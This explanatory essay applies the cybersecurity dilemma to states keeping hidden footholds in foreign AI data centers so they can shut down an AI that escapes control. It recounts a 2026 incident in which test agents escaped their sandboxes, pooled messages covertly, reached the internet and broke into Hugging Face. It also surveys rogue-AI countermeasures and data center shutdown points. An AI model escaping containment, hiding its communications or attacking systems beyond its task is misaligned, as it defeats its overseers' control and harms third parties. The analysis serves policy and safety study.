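# Emergency access to foreign AI systems and the cybersecurity dilemma

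## What is the cybersecurity dilemma?

The cybersecurity dilemma is a problem in international relations that arises when one state breaks into another's computer networks to make itself safer, and the other state finds the intruder and has reason to fear an attack. The political scientist Ben Buchanan described the problem in a 2017 book about ordinary military and intelligence hacking. It may also apply to AI, because a dangerous AI system could run in a data center abroad, where a worried government has no authority to switch it off.

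Suppose that state A fears such a system in state B. A's intelligence service steals an administrator's credentials for B's largest AI data center and keeps hidden access to its cooling controllers. A's leaders have decided to use this access only to shut the machines down if a system there escapes its operators' control, but they tell nobody. Two years later, B's engineers notice an account that logs in at odd hours and trace it to the cooling plant. They can see which machines the intruder has touched and, with luck, work out which country is responsible (a task specialists call attribution), but they cannot see what A's leaders decided to use the access for.

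A foothold is unauthorised access that an intruder keeps in order to return or act later. Emergency access is a foothold that its holder says it keeps only to disable a dangerous AI system. In this case, A holds emergency access and B is the host state. Only A's stated purpose distinguishes its access from any other foothold.

### Herz and Jervis on the security dilemma

Buchanan adapted the cybersecurity dilemma from the "security dilemma", a term John Herz introduced in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950) to describe groups that live alongside one another with no authority above them. Each group has to worry that another will attack or dominate it, so it gathers power to escape the power of the others. This makes the others feel less secure, so they prepare for the worst, and no group ends up safe. This can happen even when every group wants only to be left alone.

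Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, asked when the security dilemma is severe and when it is mild. His starting point was that many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe, which is seldom true of individuals. A householder can put bars on the windows without making the neighbours less safe. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that large threatened any state with a coast to raid or trade to cut off, whatever the British intended. Jervis added that good intentions may not last, since leaders cannot bind their successors.

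One of Jervis's historical examples resembles emergency access. Metternich, the Austrian statesman, held that every state was sovereign at home, but that a mistake at home could disturb the peace of its neighbours. Great powers, he argued, therefore had a duty to supervise smaller states and prevent such mistakes. Jervis explained the doctrine by Austria's position. Strong powers surrounded the country, revolutions abroad could spread to it, and it would already be in grave danger by the time an aggressor revealed itself. Britain, protected by the sea, could safely wait, and its leaders rejected the doctrine. A government that expects an AI accident to cross borders quickly reasons much as Metternich did.

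Given all this, Jervis asked, "why are we not all dead?" A good part of his answer rests on two variables.

The severity of the security dilemma depends partly on whether offence or defence has the advantage. Offence has it when destroying the other side's army and taking its land is easier than protecting one's own. Jervis divided this into two questions. The first is how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack, which mostly affects arms races. The second is whether it is better to strike first with the forces that already exist, which affects how dangerous a crisis becomes.

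The other variable is whether anyone can tell offence from defence. Fortifications can shelter troops but cannot occupy a neighbour's territory, so a state that relies on them menaces nobody much. With most weapons the matter is less clear. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman active in the disarmament talks between the world wars, thought a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis was a little more hopeful. One can often judge whether a weapon is more useful for attack or for protection, and anything that depends on surprise is almost always offensive. (A hidden foothold depends on surprise entirely, since the host state will close it on learning where it is.)

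The two variables combine into four situations:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offence and defence look alike | Doubly dangerous. States that want only to keep what they have acquire the same arms as aggressors and gain by striking first. Europe before 1914 comes closest. | The dilemma exists but is milder. One state's gain in safety exceeds its neighbour's loss, so both can be fairly secure. Most periods of history resemble this. |
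| Offence and defence look different | No dilemma, but aggression is possible. Peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors, and they get warning when a neighbour begins to deploy offensive weapons. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states have no reason to acquire offensive weapons, and aggressors give themselves away by doing so. |

In Jervis's view, an advantage for the defence can only soften the security dilemma, while a clear difference between offensive and defensive postures almost abolishes it. This is why much of the debate about hacking concerns what victims can infer from an intrusion.

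### Buchanan's argument

Buchanan's central claim in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) is that two states that do not trust each other will often find it prudent to break into each other's systems, even if neither means the other harm. He reaches this claim in three steps.

Buchanan begins with states that want the option to attack. A state can design, build and test a missile on its own soil, but to do precise damage with a cyber attack, it has to learn the target system from the inside, and code built for one network rarely suits another. In his own summary of *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, Buchanan adds that attackers sometimes refine their code on replicas of the target. The usual example is Stuxnet, the code with which the United States and Israel reportedly sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. The attackers first spent months if not years on reconnaissance inside Iranian networks.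 As Buchanan and Fiona Cunningham point out in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), nobody could have used the same code on North Korea's centrifuges.

States prepare intrusions in peacetime, even if they want the capability only as a deterrent or for a contingency, because starting in a crisis would almost certainly be too late. Nitro Zeus, a reported American plan for a conflict with Iran, shows how far such preparation can go. *The Security Dilemma of Cyberspace* (Kello 2017), a review of the book, describes American intrusions into Iran's financial, transportation and air defence systems, made in case nuclear diplomacy failed, while the US government was still pursuing it.

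Even states that want only to defend themselves gain from intruding into other states' networks. Buchanan's main case comes from documents that Edward Snowden leaked. In the 2000s the US National Security Agency (NSA) faced a group of Chinese hackers it called BYZANTINE CANDOR. The NSA's defenders asked the agency's own hackers for help, and these hackers got into the infrastructure the group worked through, then into five of the computers from which it launched its operations. According to Buchanan's account in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, they obtained the source code of new tools and information about future targets, including biographies of senior White House officials. The agency could feed such knowledge into automated systems that stop an intrusion as it arrives, and by 2011 it was using these systems against 28 major categories of threat. In an interview for Defense One's *Writing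 the Rules of Cyberwar* (2017), Buchanan wondered whether the Chinese would have known that the Americans' purpose was defensive if they had found them on those five machines.

In the last step, a state finds the intruder but has little way of knowing what the intruder wants, since the same access can serve several ends. Buchanan notes that hackers wiped computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco and at Sony with no more access than a defensive intrusion requires. An intruder can also break something by accident. Snowden attributed a 2012 outage of the Syrian internet to a spying operation that went wrong, though Buchanan acknowledges that the details are hard to confirm.

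Kello identifies another difference from the world Jervis described, in which rivals often had reliable information about each other's forces even when they doubted each other's intentions. Rivals with cyber weapons lack reliable information about both, because these weapons work only as long as they stay secret. A cautious state therefore assumes the worst. If the host state acts on that assumption, by intruding in turn or striking first, the access holder sees what looks like proof of hostility, and each side has new reasons to break in.

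Emergency access is hard to place in this scheme. Its motive is defensive, as the NSA's was, but the NSA's operators only needed to watch. A must be able to stop a data center, which takes the kind of preparation that went into Stuxnet.

### Espionage, prepositioning and attack

People use "cyber attack" for almost any intrusion, which obscures the distinction the dilemma depends on. It is easier to sort intrusions by what they do to the network.

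Espionage copies information from systems and leaves them working as before. Prepositioning means gaining and keeping footholds in peacetime so that the intruder's government can order disruption later. It also leaves everything working, although the intruder may map the systems, collect passwords or plant code. An attack changes something by deleting data, locking out the operators, or halting or ruining a machine.

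The American military calls prepositioning "operational preparation of the environment". A 2010 Pentagon definition, reproduced in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, covers both searching for a system's vulnerabilities and "actions taken to assure future access and/or control". State A's emergency access fits this definition. State A also makes a promise about how it will use the access, but inspecting the network cannot reveal that promise. Air University's *Operational Preparation of the Homeland* identifies the Chinese "Typhoon" intrusions into American infrastructure, of which Volt Typhoon is the best known, as prepositioning too.

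All three activities begin in the same way. The operators choose a target and study it. They get in, perhaps with a stolen password or through a software flaw, and set up a covert channel for sending commands. They gain wider privileges, move from machine to machine towards the systems they care about, and learn how the network behaves. The activities differ only after this point, when the spy copies files, the attacker triggers the damage, and the state that is prepositioning waits.

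Intruders who break into a network to spy can also later use the same access to attack it. Hackers cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in 2015, and there is some evidence that they first entered the networks to spy. Investigators concluded that the attackers' greatest strength was their long reconnaissance rather than their tools. If defenders had caught them during that reconnaissance, they would have found intruders learning how a power grid works, which spies interested in power grids would also do.

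### Criticisms and replies

In *Roundtable 10-6*, Nye, Kollars and colleagues (2018) debated Buchanan's book on H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of international relations, and Buchanan replied. The reviewers liked his account of how intrusions work but disagreed with him about its implications.

Rebecca Slayton objected to the assumption that offence dominates cyberspace. She argued that the balance between offence and defence varies and has to be worked out for particular pairs of adversaries. For example, getting into an internet-connected office network is far easier than getting into a physically isolated one in a hostile country and staying there. She was also surprised that Buchanan's remedies included better basic defences, since these would be futile if offence always had the advantage.

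Buchanan agreed about the pairs and said he had never meant anything else. But he thought policymakers' beliefs about the balance mattered more than the balance itself, as in 1914, and many policymakers believe that offence has the advantage. In Jervis's table, Slayton would move parts of cyberspace into the defence-advantage column, and Buchanan answers that leaders behave as if all of it were still in the offence-advantage column. The reviewers all accepted that a victim has trouble telling one kind of intrusion from another, so none of them disputed cyberspace's row in the table.

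Some of Slayton's less prominent points matter more for emergency access. Buchanan had written that an intruder can stay in a network indefinitely before acting. Slayton answered that access becomes less reliable over time. Systems without an internet connection are hard to stay inside, the chance of discovery grows with time, and the owner may change the system at any moment and unknowingly close the hole the intruder used. A state that keeps access for an emergency that could come at any time would therefore have to keep renewing it, and would risk exposure each time.

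She also faulted Buchanan's definition, which says that states intrude to assure their own *cyber*security. The United States and Israel hacked Iran's enrichment plants to protect Israel from an Iranian nuclear weapon, not to protect anyone's computers. Her correction seems right, and Buchanan's reply does not address it. If the definition is widened to include intrusions made for other security reasons, the dilemma also covers state A, which is worried about an AI accident.

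Nina Kollars and Kello both thought the book focused too narrowly on states. Skilled hackers move between government work, private firms and their own projects, so a victim often cannot tell whether a state ordered an intrusion, encouraged it or merely benefited from it. That doubt might keep a government from retaliating. Buchanan welcomed the line of research but was more sceptical about the power of individuals. No private hacker could have built the "Great Cannon", which China made out of its national firewall and used against the software site GitHub in 2015. The objection is probably weaker in the data center case, because an intruder who stays in the cooling controls for two years and steals nothing does not look much like a criminal.

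Jon Lindsay disagreed most deeply. He accepted that states will keep breaking into each other's networks but doubted that this makes war more likely. The superpowers spied on each other aggressively throughout the Cold War, and each learned what the other cared about. A state that discovers how thoroughly a rival has penetrated its systems may make concessions because it concludes that it would lose a war. An intruder also has a reason to hold back, because a failed attack exposes its methods and ends the intelligence they provided.

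Buchanan conceded that no state had yet answered a cyber attack with a physical strike, but he called the evidence mixed. In 1998, during high tension with Iraq, American officials feared that a breach of military computers was the prelude to an attack by Saddam Hussein's hackers, but the culprits were three teenagers and a 20-year-old. Around the same time, the deputy secretary of defense told Congress that a Russian espionage campaign had put the country "in the middle of a cyber war". Buchanan worries that a state will discover a similar breach during a crisis, when leaders are less restrained. Jervis came to a middle position. In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), he and Jason Healey argued that hacking relieves pressure in quiet times and may add to it in acute crises. Healey and Singh still called the question one of the most debated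 in the field in *Amplifiers and Dampeners of Cyber Escalation* (2025).

Lindsay's point about holding back is the most reassuring of these for ordinary espionage, because a spy who attacks gives up a source. It does not apply well to emergency access. A's foothold in the cooling plant exists only for disruption and yields little intelligence that A would lose by attacking.

### Loss of control, and what a shutdown would have to stop

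The emergency A has in mind is a loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human control and its operators cannot readily stop it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared the definitions in use and found that even the two with the broadest backing disagree. The International AI Safety Report's definition implies that there is no clear path to regaining control, while the one in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not require the loss to be irreversible. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal has a still broader definition, which includes a system behaving contrary to its operators' instructions.

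Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control, based on how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt. *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. *Strict loss of control* is permanent, and their example is human extinction.

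A foreign off switch would add little in a case of deviation, because the operators can handle that themselves, and it would come too late after strict loss of control. The case for it rests on bounded loss of control, and on the hope of catching something worse while it is still bounded. The host state, B, also has an interest in how loss of control is defined, because if A used the Senate bill's wording, a fairly ordinary malfunction could count as grounds for shutting down B's data center.

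Stopping the system means reaching the equipment it runs on. A large AI model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs it. Training a model, or serving it to many users, takes thousands of specialised chips. These sit in racks, connected by a network fast enough for them to work as a single machine. They also need storage for the weights and scheduling software to assign the work. Electricity reaches the chips through a substation, transformers and breakers, with batteries and generators as backup. Nearly all of it turns into heat, which pumps and chillers must remove continuously. If the cooling fails, the chips slow down and then shut off to prevent damage, often within minutes.

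The computers that control physical equipment such as breakers and pumps are called operational technology, and they are often on a separate network from the chips. An outsider could stop the AI system by cancelling its jobs, cutting its connections, opening the breakers or halting the coolant. Any of these would stop only what runs in that building, and a copy of the weights elsewhere would still work. A military planner would choose the same targets to disable the data center in a war.

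## Why would a state want access before an AI emergency?

State A could simply wait. If an AI system in state B escaped its operators, A could telephone B's government, and if that failed it could try to break into the data center then. The argument for keeping a foothold there in peacetime has to show that waiting would be too late. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The dangerous system runs abroad, where A has no authority over the machines.
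2. The host state cannot stop it, or will not.
3. Within hours, the system becomes much harder to contain.
4. Breaking in takes longer than that, so A has to be inside beforehand.
5. Everything else A could do would fail or would cause more harm.

An argument that depends on five claims can be weak even if each one sounds plausible. A needs all five to be true in the same emergency, and it also needs the foothold to work on the day and the AI system to still be in the building. If each claim had an 80 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold together about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The 80 per cent is invented, and the claims are not really independent, since a host that hides the problem also uses up the hours in which others could act.

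### Would the host state fail to stop it?

A dangerous AI system could be in another country. Companies in both the United States and China train advanced models, so each government has to think about systems that it cannot order anyone to switch off.

It is harder to say whether the host would fail to act. B might not believe there is an emergency. A study for the American research organisation RAND, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no clear consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to loss of control, or on what the best warning signs would be. The safety frameworks that AI companies publish also lack clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Two competent governments could therefore disagree about whether the same system poses an emergency, and a foothold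 would let A act on its own judgment.

B might also refuse to shut the system down, either because it is valuable to B's economy or army, or because B suspects that A invented the danger to get a rival's data center turned off. If A then disabled the machines anyway, it would be acting against B's explicit wishes, which is hard to distinguish from sabotage.

Or B might want to stop the system but be unable to. If B only lacks a plan, technical advice would help more than a hidden foothold. If the AI system has taken over the controls B's engineers would use, a foothold in those controls may not work. Emergency access helps most when B has lost control of the data center's computers and A's access runs through equipment the AI system has not reached. A foothold in the power or cooling plant is therefore likely to be more useful than one among the chips. Even then, B's engineers on site could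 open the breakers by hand, so A's access adds something only if nobody there will do that.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is an AI model that carries out long tasks by using software tools.) Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, calling the incident "possibly the first of its kind". OpenAI has published an unusually detailed timeline of the incident, which makes it useful evidence on whether hours matter in an emergency.

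According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was running ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep them off the internet.

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks may have no solution. Agents stuck on the unsolved tasks looked for answers elsewhere. They turned an internal service for downloading software packages into a message board, where they pooled their discoveries. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93 per cent were among the 198. They also used the service to reach the internet, and guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions. No human had directed them to attack anyone.

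The dates below come from that account and from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left each other messages and reached the internet during training | An internal team saw instances of both |
| 27 June | Scanned the research network | An alert went off, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
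| 4–7 July | Overloaded the package service until it failed | OpenAI found that an intruder had administrator control, blocked the known routes and resumed testing |
| 8–13 July | Got back onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible |
| 16–17 July | Continued to probe OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face announced a breach, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
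| 19–20 July | Gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to stop the test and connect it to the breach |

The agents ran their first commands on a Hugging Face server on 11 July. In under 13 hours they went from one small part of the company's infrastructure to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of servers managed together). They eventually ran code on 41 machines and downloaded four private code repositories. This supports the claim that hours matter, because a government that needed two days to agree on a response would have agreed only after the agents had administrator-level access.

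Eleven days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alert that made OpenAI stop them, even though the company owned the machines, employed the people who had designed the test, and had already seen several warnings. A foreign government with access to the cooling plant would have had no reason to use that access, because the plant would have looked normal. To notice the problem sooner, it would have had to read the agents' messages or OpenAI's monitoring logs. A state that wants to know when to use its emergency access therefore needs to spy on the AI system as well, which gives the host state even more reason for alarm if it discovers the intrusion.

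Finding everything that needed to stop also took time. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. By 23 July the company reported that it had shut down all work involving the model family chiefly responsible, and two days later it stopped training and running the model. On 29 July it shut down one more saved version that was still handling a little traffic. Agents from a different model had also found some of the access keys that the earlier agents left behind, and on 19 July used them to regain administrator control.

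The incident belongs near the mild end of Stix and colleagues' scale of loss of control, because the harm was modest and OpenAI contained it once it understood what was happening. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", and there were others that summer. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

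Somani and colleagues had warned a year earlier that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. Emergency access would not solve this problem, because it shortens only the time between recognising an emergency and acting on it. In the one case with a detailed public timeline, recognising the emergency took most of the time.

### What could a foothold switch off?

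A state could try to shut down a foreign AI system through the data center's computing, network, power or cooling layer. These options differ in how much else would stop and how easily someone could undo the shutdown.

| Layer | What disabling it does | What limits the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Cancels the AI system's jobs and leaves the rest of the building running | The operator can restart the jobs, and so can the AI system if it has administrator rights |
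| Network | Cuts the AI system off from the outside world | The system keeps running inside, and another connection may survive |
| Power | Stops every machine on that supply | Batteries and generators take over unless they stop too |
| Cooling | Makes the chips slow down and then shut off as they heat up | Staff can restore the coolant, and a badly judged shutdown may ruin hardware |

Cancelling jobs does the least damage but is also the easiest to reverse. Cutting the power or cooling is more likely to work against a system that resists, but it also stops everyone else's work in the building. A large data center may serve banks and hospitals alongside its AI customers, and A might not know which halls serve which customers.

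A copy of the weights in another building would survive all of these. Running one copy takes far fewer chips than training the model did, so a copy could run on rented servers almost anywhere. If the system had placed copies in five countries, A would need a foothold in each place, and it could not have known years earlier which ones to choose.

Emergency access is therefore useful only after someone recognises the emergency and before the first copy gets out. Any estimate of how long that interval lasts is a guess. The agents at Hugging Face spread in hours, but they were mostly spreading small scripts and stolen passwords. One of the larger files they took was 731 megabytes, whereas the weights of a leading model can take up hundreds of gigabytes or more. Moving that much data takes longer and is easier for defenders to notice.

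### Vermeer's global options

Once a system has spread, governments would have to consider measures that work in many places at once. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper by Vermeer (2025), examines three, all of which the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice. It assumes that an AI system has spread around the world, or is about to, and threatens human well-being and the survival of the US government. Players faced a similar crisis in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, where they had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents (Smith, Boudreaux et al., *Infinite Potential*, 2025).

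The most drastic option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, in which a nuclear warhead exploded in space induces high voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. The field can peak at 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna and perhaps destroy the small components connected to it. But buildings weaken the pulse considerably. Windowless metal siding cuts the field to a tenth, and Vermeer suspects that the construction of large computing facilities may shield them especially well.

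The pulse is also strong over a smaller area than one might expect. To reach peak strength, the warhead has to explode less than about 100 kilometres up, and the field then exceeds three quarters of its peak over only some 100,000 square kilometres. By Vermeer's estimate, covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 detonations. Covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150:

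(0.1 × 150,000,000 km²) ÷ 100,000 km² = 150

The detonations would also have to be staggered, because the upper atmosphere needs time to recover after each one.

Vermeer argues that the pulse would be a viable option only on four assumptions:

- It would actually damage the equipment the AI system depends on. He thinks nobody can establish this without setting one off.
- The United States would have enough suitable warheads, and the means to deliver them.
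- The pulse would hurt the AI system more than it hurt the people fighting it, who also need electricity and computers.
- Other nuclear powers would not retaliate.

His strongest warning is about retaliation. Unless governments had talked beforehand and the United States could signal its purpose credibly, the attack "would look exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike", and even partner nations might respond in kind. State A has the same difficulty with its foothold, though the danger is far smaller.

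Shutting down the internet would be less violent, but Vermeer doubts that the United States could do it alone. He considers three ways:

- *Routing.* The networks that make up the internet constantly tell one another which addresses they can reach. If all the large backbone providers withdrew this information at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. Washington would need control of nearly all of them simultaneously, and many are foreign.
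- *Names.* The domain name system translates web addresses into the numbers that computers use. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States, so this may be the most practical of the three. But other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would continue for about a day, and a capable AI system could use the numbers directly.
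- *Cables and exchanges.* There are more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the top 10 to 20 exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but the rest would find other routes.

Any of these would at best contain the AI system. People would still have to remove it from every infected machine, without the internet to organise the work.

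The last option is to use software to attack the rogue AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that copy themselves widely and use up the computing power the rogue system needs, and a "hunter/killer AI" that would find and delete it. He considers these more likely to work than the other options, though highly speculative. A hunter/killer AI could use whole data centers, while the rogue system had to rely on computing power it could steal. But the hunter/killer AI might need so much independence to defeat the rogue system that its makers could lose control of it too.

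The weakness of the global measures does not show that states need a foothold ready. Vermeer's options look bad against a system that has already spread around the world, but a foothold in one data center would be useless against that system too. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to a cluster of data centers or a region. He thinks these would probably be better than a pulse where authorities can identify a specific target.

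If the system is still in one known building, A should compare using its foothold with the other ways of stopping the machines there. A could try to persuade B to act and, if that failed, bomb the site. Unlike an air strike, a shutdown through the cooling controls would probably kill nobody and leave the building standing. This seems to be the best argument for emergency access, but it depends on B having refused to act and A being willing to use force.

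### Preparation and decay

Past operations suggest that A would have to start work well before an emergency. The security company Symantec found that work on the earliest known version of Stuxnet, the code that sabotaged Iran's centrifuges, dated back to November 2005, and that this version was in circulation by November 2007. The hackers who cut off electricity in Ukraine in December 2015 appear to have entered the power companies' networks more than six months earlier.

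Both cases probably overstate what A would need. Stuxnet had to damage centrifuges slowly while its victims believed nothing was wrong, and it targeted unusual machines. A wants to stop a data center once, openly. Much of the cooling and power equipment in data centers is also commercial and well documented. A's operators would still have to learn which controllers serve which halls, what the backup systems do when a pump stops, and whether staff can override a remote command. This might take human operators weeks rather than years, but it would be hard to do in an afternoon.

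Preparing early creates another problem, because access does not last. Max Smeets, a political scientist, argued in *A Matter of Time* (2018) that cyber weapons stay useful for less time than other weapons. How long they last depends on technical matters, such as the flaw a weapon exploits and the kind of access it needs, and on who is attacking and defending. He concluded that this favours great powers, because they are better able to keep replacing weapons that stop working.

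Losing access over time is a bigger problem for emergency access than for most military uses. A general planning a cyber attack can influence when the war starts, or at least see it coming, and can renew the access beforehand. An AI emergency might come next week or in nine years. If a foothold has a 95 per cent chance of surviving any given month, the chance that it still works after two years is about 29 per cent (0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.29). Each renewal would carry the risk of exposure that Slayton's criticism implies, and A could not properly test whether the shutdown works, because a realistic test would shut down the data center.

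AI may be further shortening how long footholds last. Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), noted in November 2026 that major technology providers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers, had received more than a thousand fixes in a month (Martin 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Each fix may remove a flaw that some intelligence service was using, without the defender ever knowing. Access that relies on a stolen password is less vulnerable to these fixes, and lasts until somebody changes the password or notices an unusual login.

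### Could AI break in on the day?

The long preparation times are those of human teams, and AI models now do some of the same work in hours. If a state could get into a foreign data center in less than a day, it would have little reason to maintain secret access for years beforehand.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this with "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to break into and take over. In the spring of 2026, its ranges were small and undefended, and the models already had access when they started. AISI found that under these conditions, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a range called "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and a harder one called "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10.

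By December the institute had built a much tougher range, Zero Energy, in consultation with the NCSC. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a company network whose security design had been reviewed, with no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in and took over the network in every completed run, without human help. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never managed it. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

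AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The public cannot use the models without these safeguards, which should reassure ordinary companies somewhat, but not state B, because a government could train or modify its own model. The missing security team matters more than the missing safeguards, since the operators of a major AI data center presumably employ a good one.

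Results on real products are less one-sided. The AI security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware in a suite called FrontierCyber. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones, 39 per cent of the hard ones and none in the top "Elite" category. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 17 per cent of the hard challenges, so progress is quick. But A would need to get into the systems in one particular building on a particular day. A 39 per cent success rate across a range of targets is useful to an attacker who can choose among them, but too low for A, which can't. Repeated attempts would help less than if each were independent, because a failed attempt may alert the defenders and the next one meets the same defences.

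The Hugging Face incident provides some evidence about real targets that simulations lack. The agents used previously unknown flaws to get through a real company's defences, without anyone having prepared the way in beforehand. But they could follow whatever access they found, and did not have to reach a specific pump controller that might sit on a separate network.

Gaining access is also only part of a cyber operation. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) gives three reasons why cyber attacks have rarely had the large, lasting effects people predicted: attackers could not be confident what their operations would do, secrecy rules hindered them, and they could not gather enough experts for sophisticated attacks on a large scale. He expects AI to help mainly by easing the shortage of experts.

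That would let A find its way into B's data center much faster, but A might still be unsure what would happen if it stopped the coolant. This uncertainty could matter a great deal in an emergency, because a shutdown that only partly works might undermine B's own attempts to regain control. A can learn some of what it needs to know without a foothold in B's systems, for instance by buying the same equipment and practising on it. If A did this and relied on AI to get in later, B would have no foothold to discover in peacetime.

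Defenders also have AI, and it is not clear whether they or attackers gain more from it. Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, thinks attackers do for now, because defenders cannot yet use AI as freely. Martin's report on his argument notes that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates and that no comparable rise in attacks had followed. Two months later, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had seen a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September, though none exploited new kinds of weakness. The attacks mostly succeeded because of basic security failures, which should be less common at a well-run AI data center.

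If defences do improve, it would be harder to break in at short notice. A state that wanted that option would therefore be tempted to get inside now. But better detection would also make B more likely to catch A there, so the case for standing access would grow stronger in the same places where keeping it was most dangerous.

AI seems to have weakened the claim that A must already be inside a network before an emergency, especially for ordinary office networks. But nobody has publicly shown a model breaking into the power or cooling controls of a guarded AI data center within hours and shutting it down predictably. A cautious government could still want access in advance for that kind of attack, although models are quickly getting closer to this capability and a foothold planted in 2026 may look pointless by 2028.

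Another reason to hesitate before relying on AI for a fast break-in is that A would be releasing autonomous hacking agents into a foreign network during an emergency involving an autonomous AI system. OpenAI's agents targeted other companies because they were stuck on their assigned task. A's agents might also target other systems if they could not get into the cooling plant.

### What have governments proposed in public?

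American lawmakers have openly proposed an emergency power to shut down AI systems, but it would work through the companies that develop them. The Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress on 23 July 2026 and cited the Hugging Face incident as an example. As *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains, the bill would require large developers to have the technical means to slow down, suspend or shut off their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. Developers would also have to report serious incidents, but only those outside structured testing, and the Hugging Face incident happened during a test.

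A power that depends on the developer's cooperation would do little about a data center under another government's authority. Vermeer's paper considers what the United States could do alone, but it recommends planning with other countries before a crisis. It is a researcher's analysis, not government policy. Under MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction), a proposed deterrence regime, states would threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. That purpose differs from stopping a system that its operators can no longer control.

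None of these proposals shows that a government has emergency access or is asking for it. This lack of evidence is a poor guide to what intelligence services do, because a state that admitted having such a foothold would prompt the host to search for it.

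## What did investigators find in the Volt Typhoon case?

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that, according to the US government, works for the Chinese state and has kept access to American infrastructure networks for years. It is the best-documented public case of a host state finding such access and trying to determine its purpose. US agencies concluded that the group wanted to be able to disrupt services such as power and water in a future crisis. They had plenty of direct evidence of the intrusions, but had to infer their purpose from the group's behavior.

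### Microsoft's disclosure and the KV botnet

On 24 May 2023, Microsoft's *Volt Typhoon targets US critical infrastructure with living-off-the-land techniques* publicly identified a state-sponsored group based in China that usually concentrated on espionage. Since mid-2021 the group had broken into organisations in Guam, a Pacific island territory with major American military bases, and elsewhere in the United States. Microsoft judged with moderate confidence that the group was developing the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. The victims also included manufacturers, construction firms and educational organisations, as Bamber and Shelley note in *Major Cyber Incident* (2026). Disrupting communications would not require access to most of these, so Microsoft had some reason to limit its confidence.

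The group hid its location by infecting old Cisco and Netgear routers in homes and small offices with malware and sending its traffic through them. A victim saw a connection from an ordinary router instead of one from China. Investigators called the hijacked routers the KV botnet.

US authorities first disrupted the botnet in December 2023, when they deleted the malware from infected routers under a court order. The Justice Department confirmed the operation at the end of January 2024. Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecommunications company Lumen, had discovered the botnet and helped the government investigate it, according to Lumen's *Silent Train* (2026).

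### The advisory of February 2024

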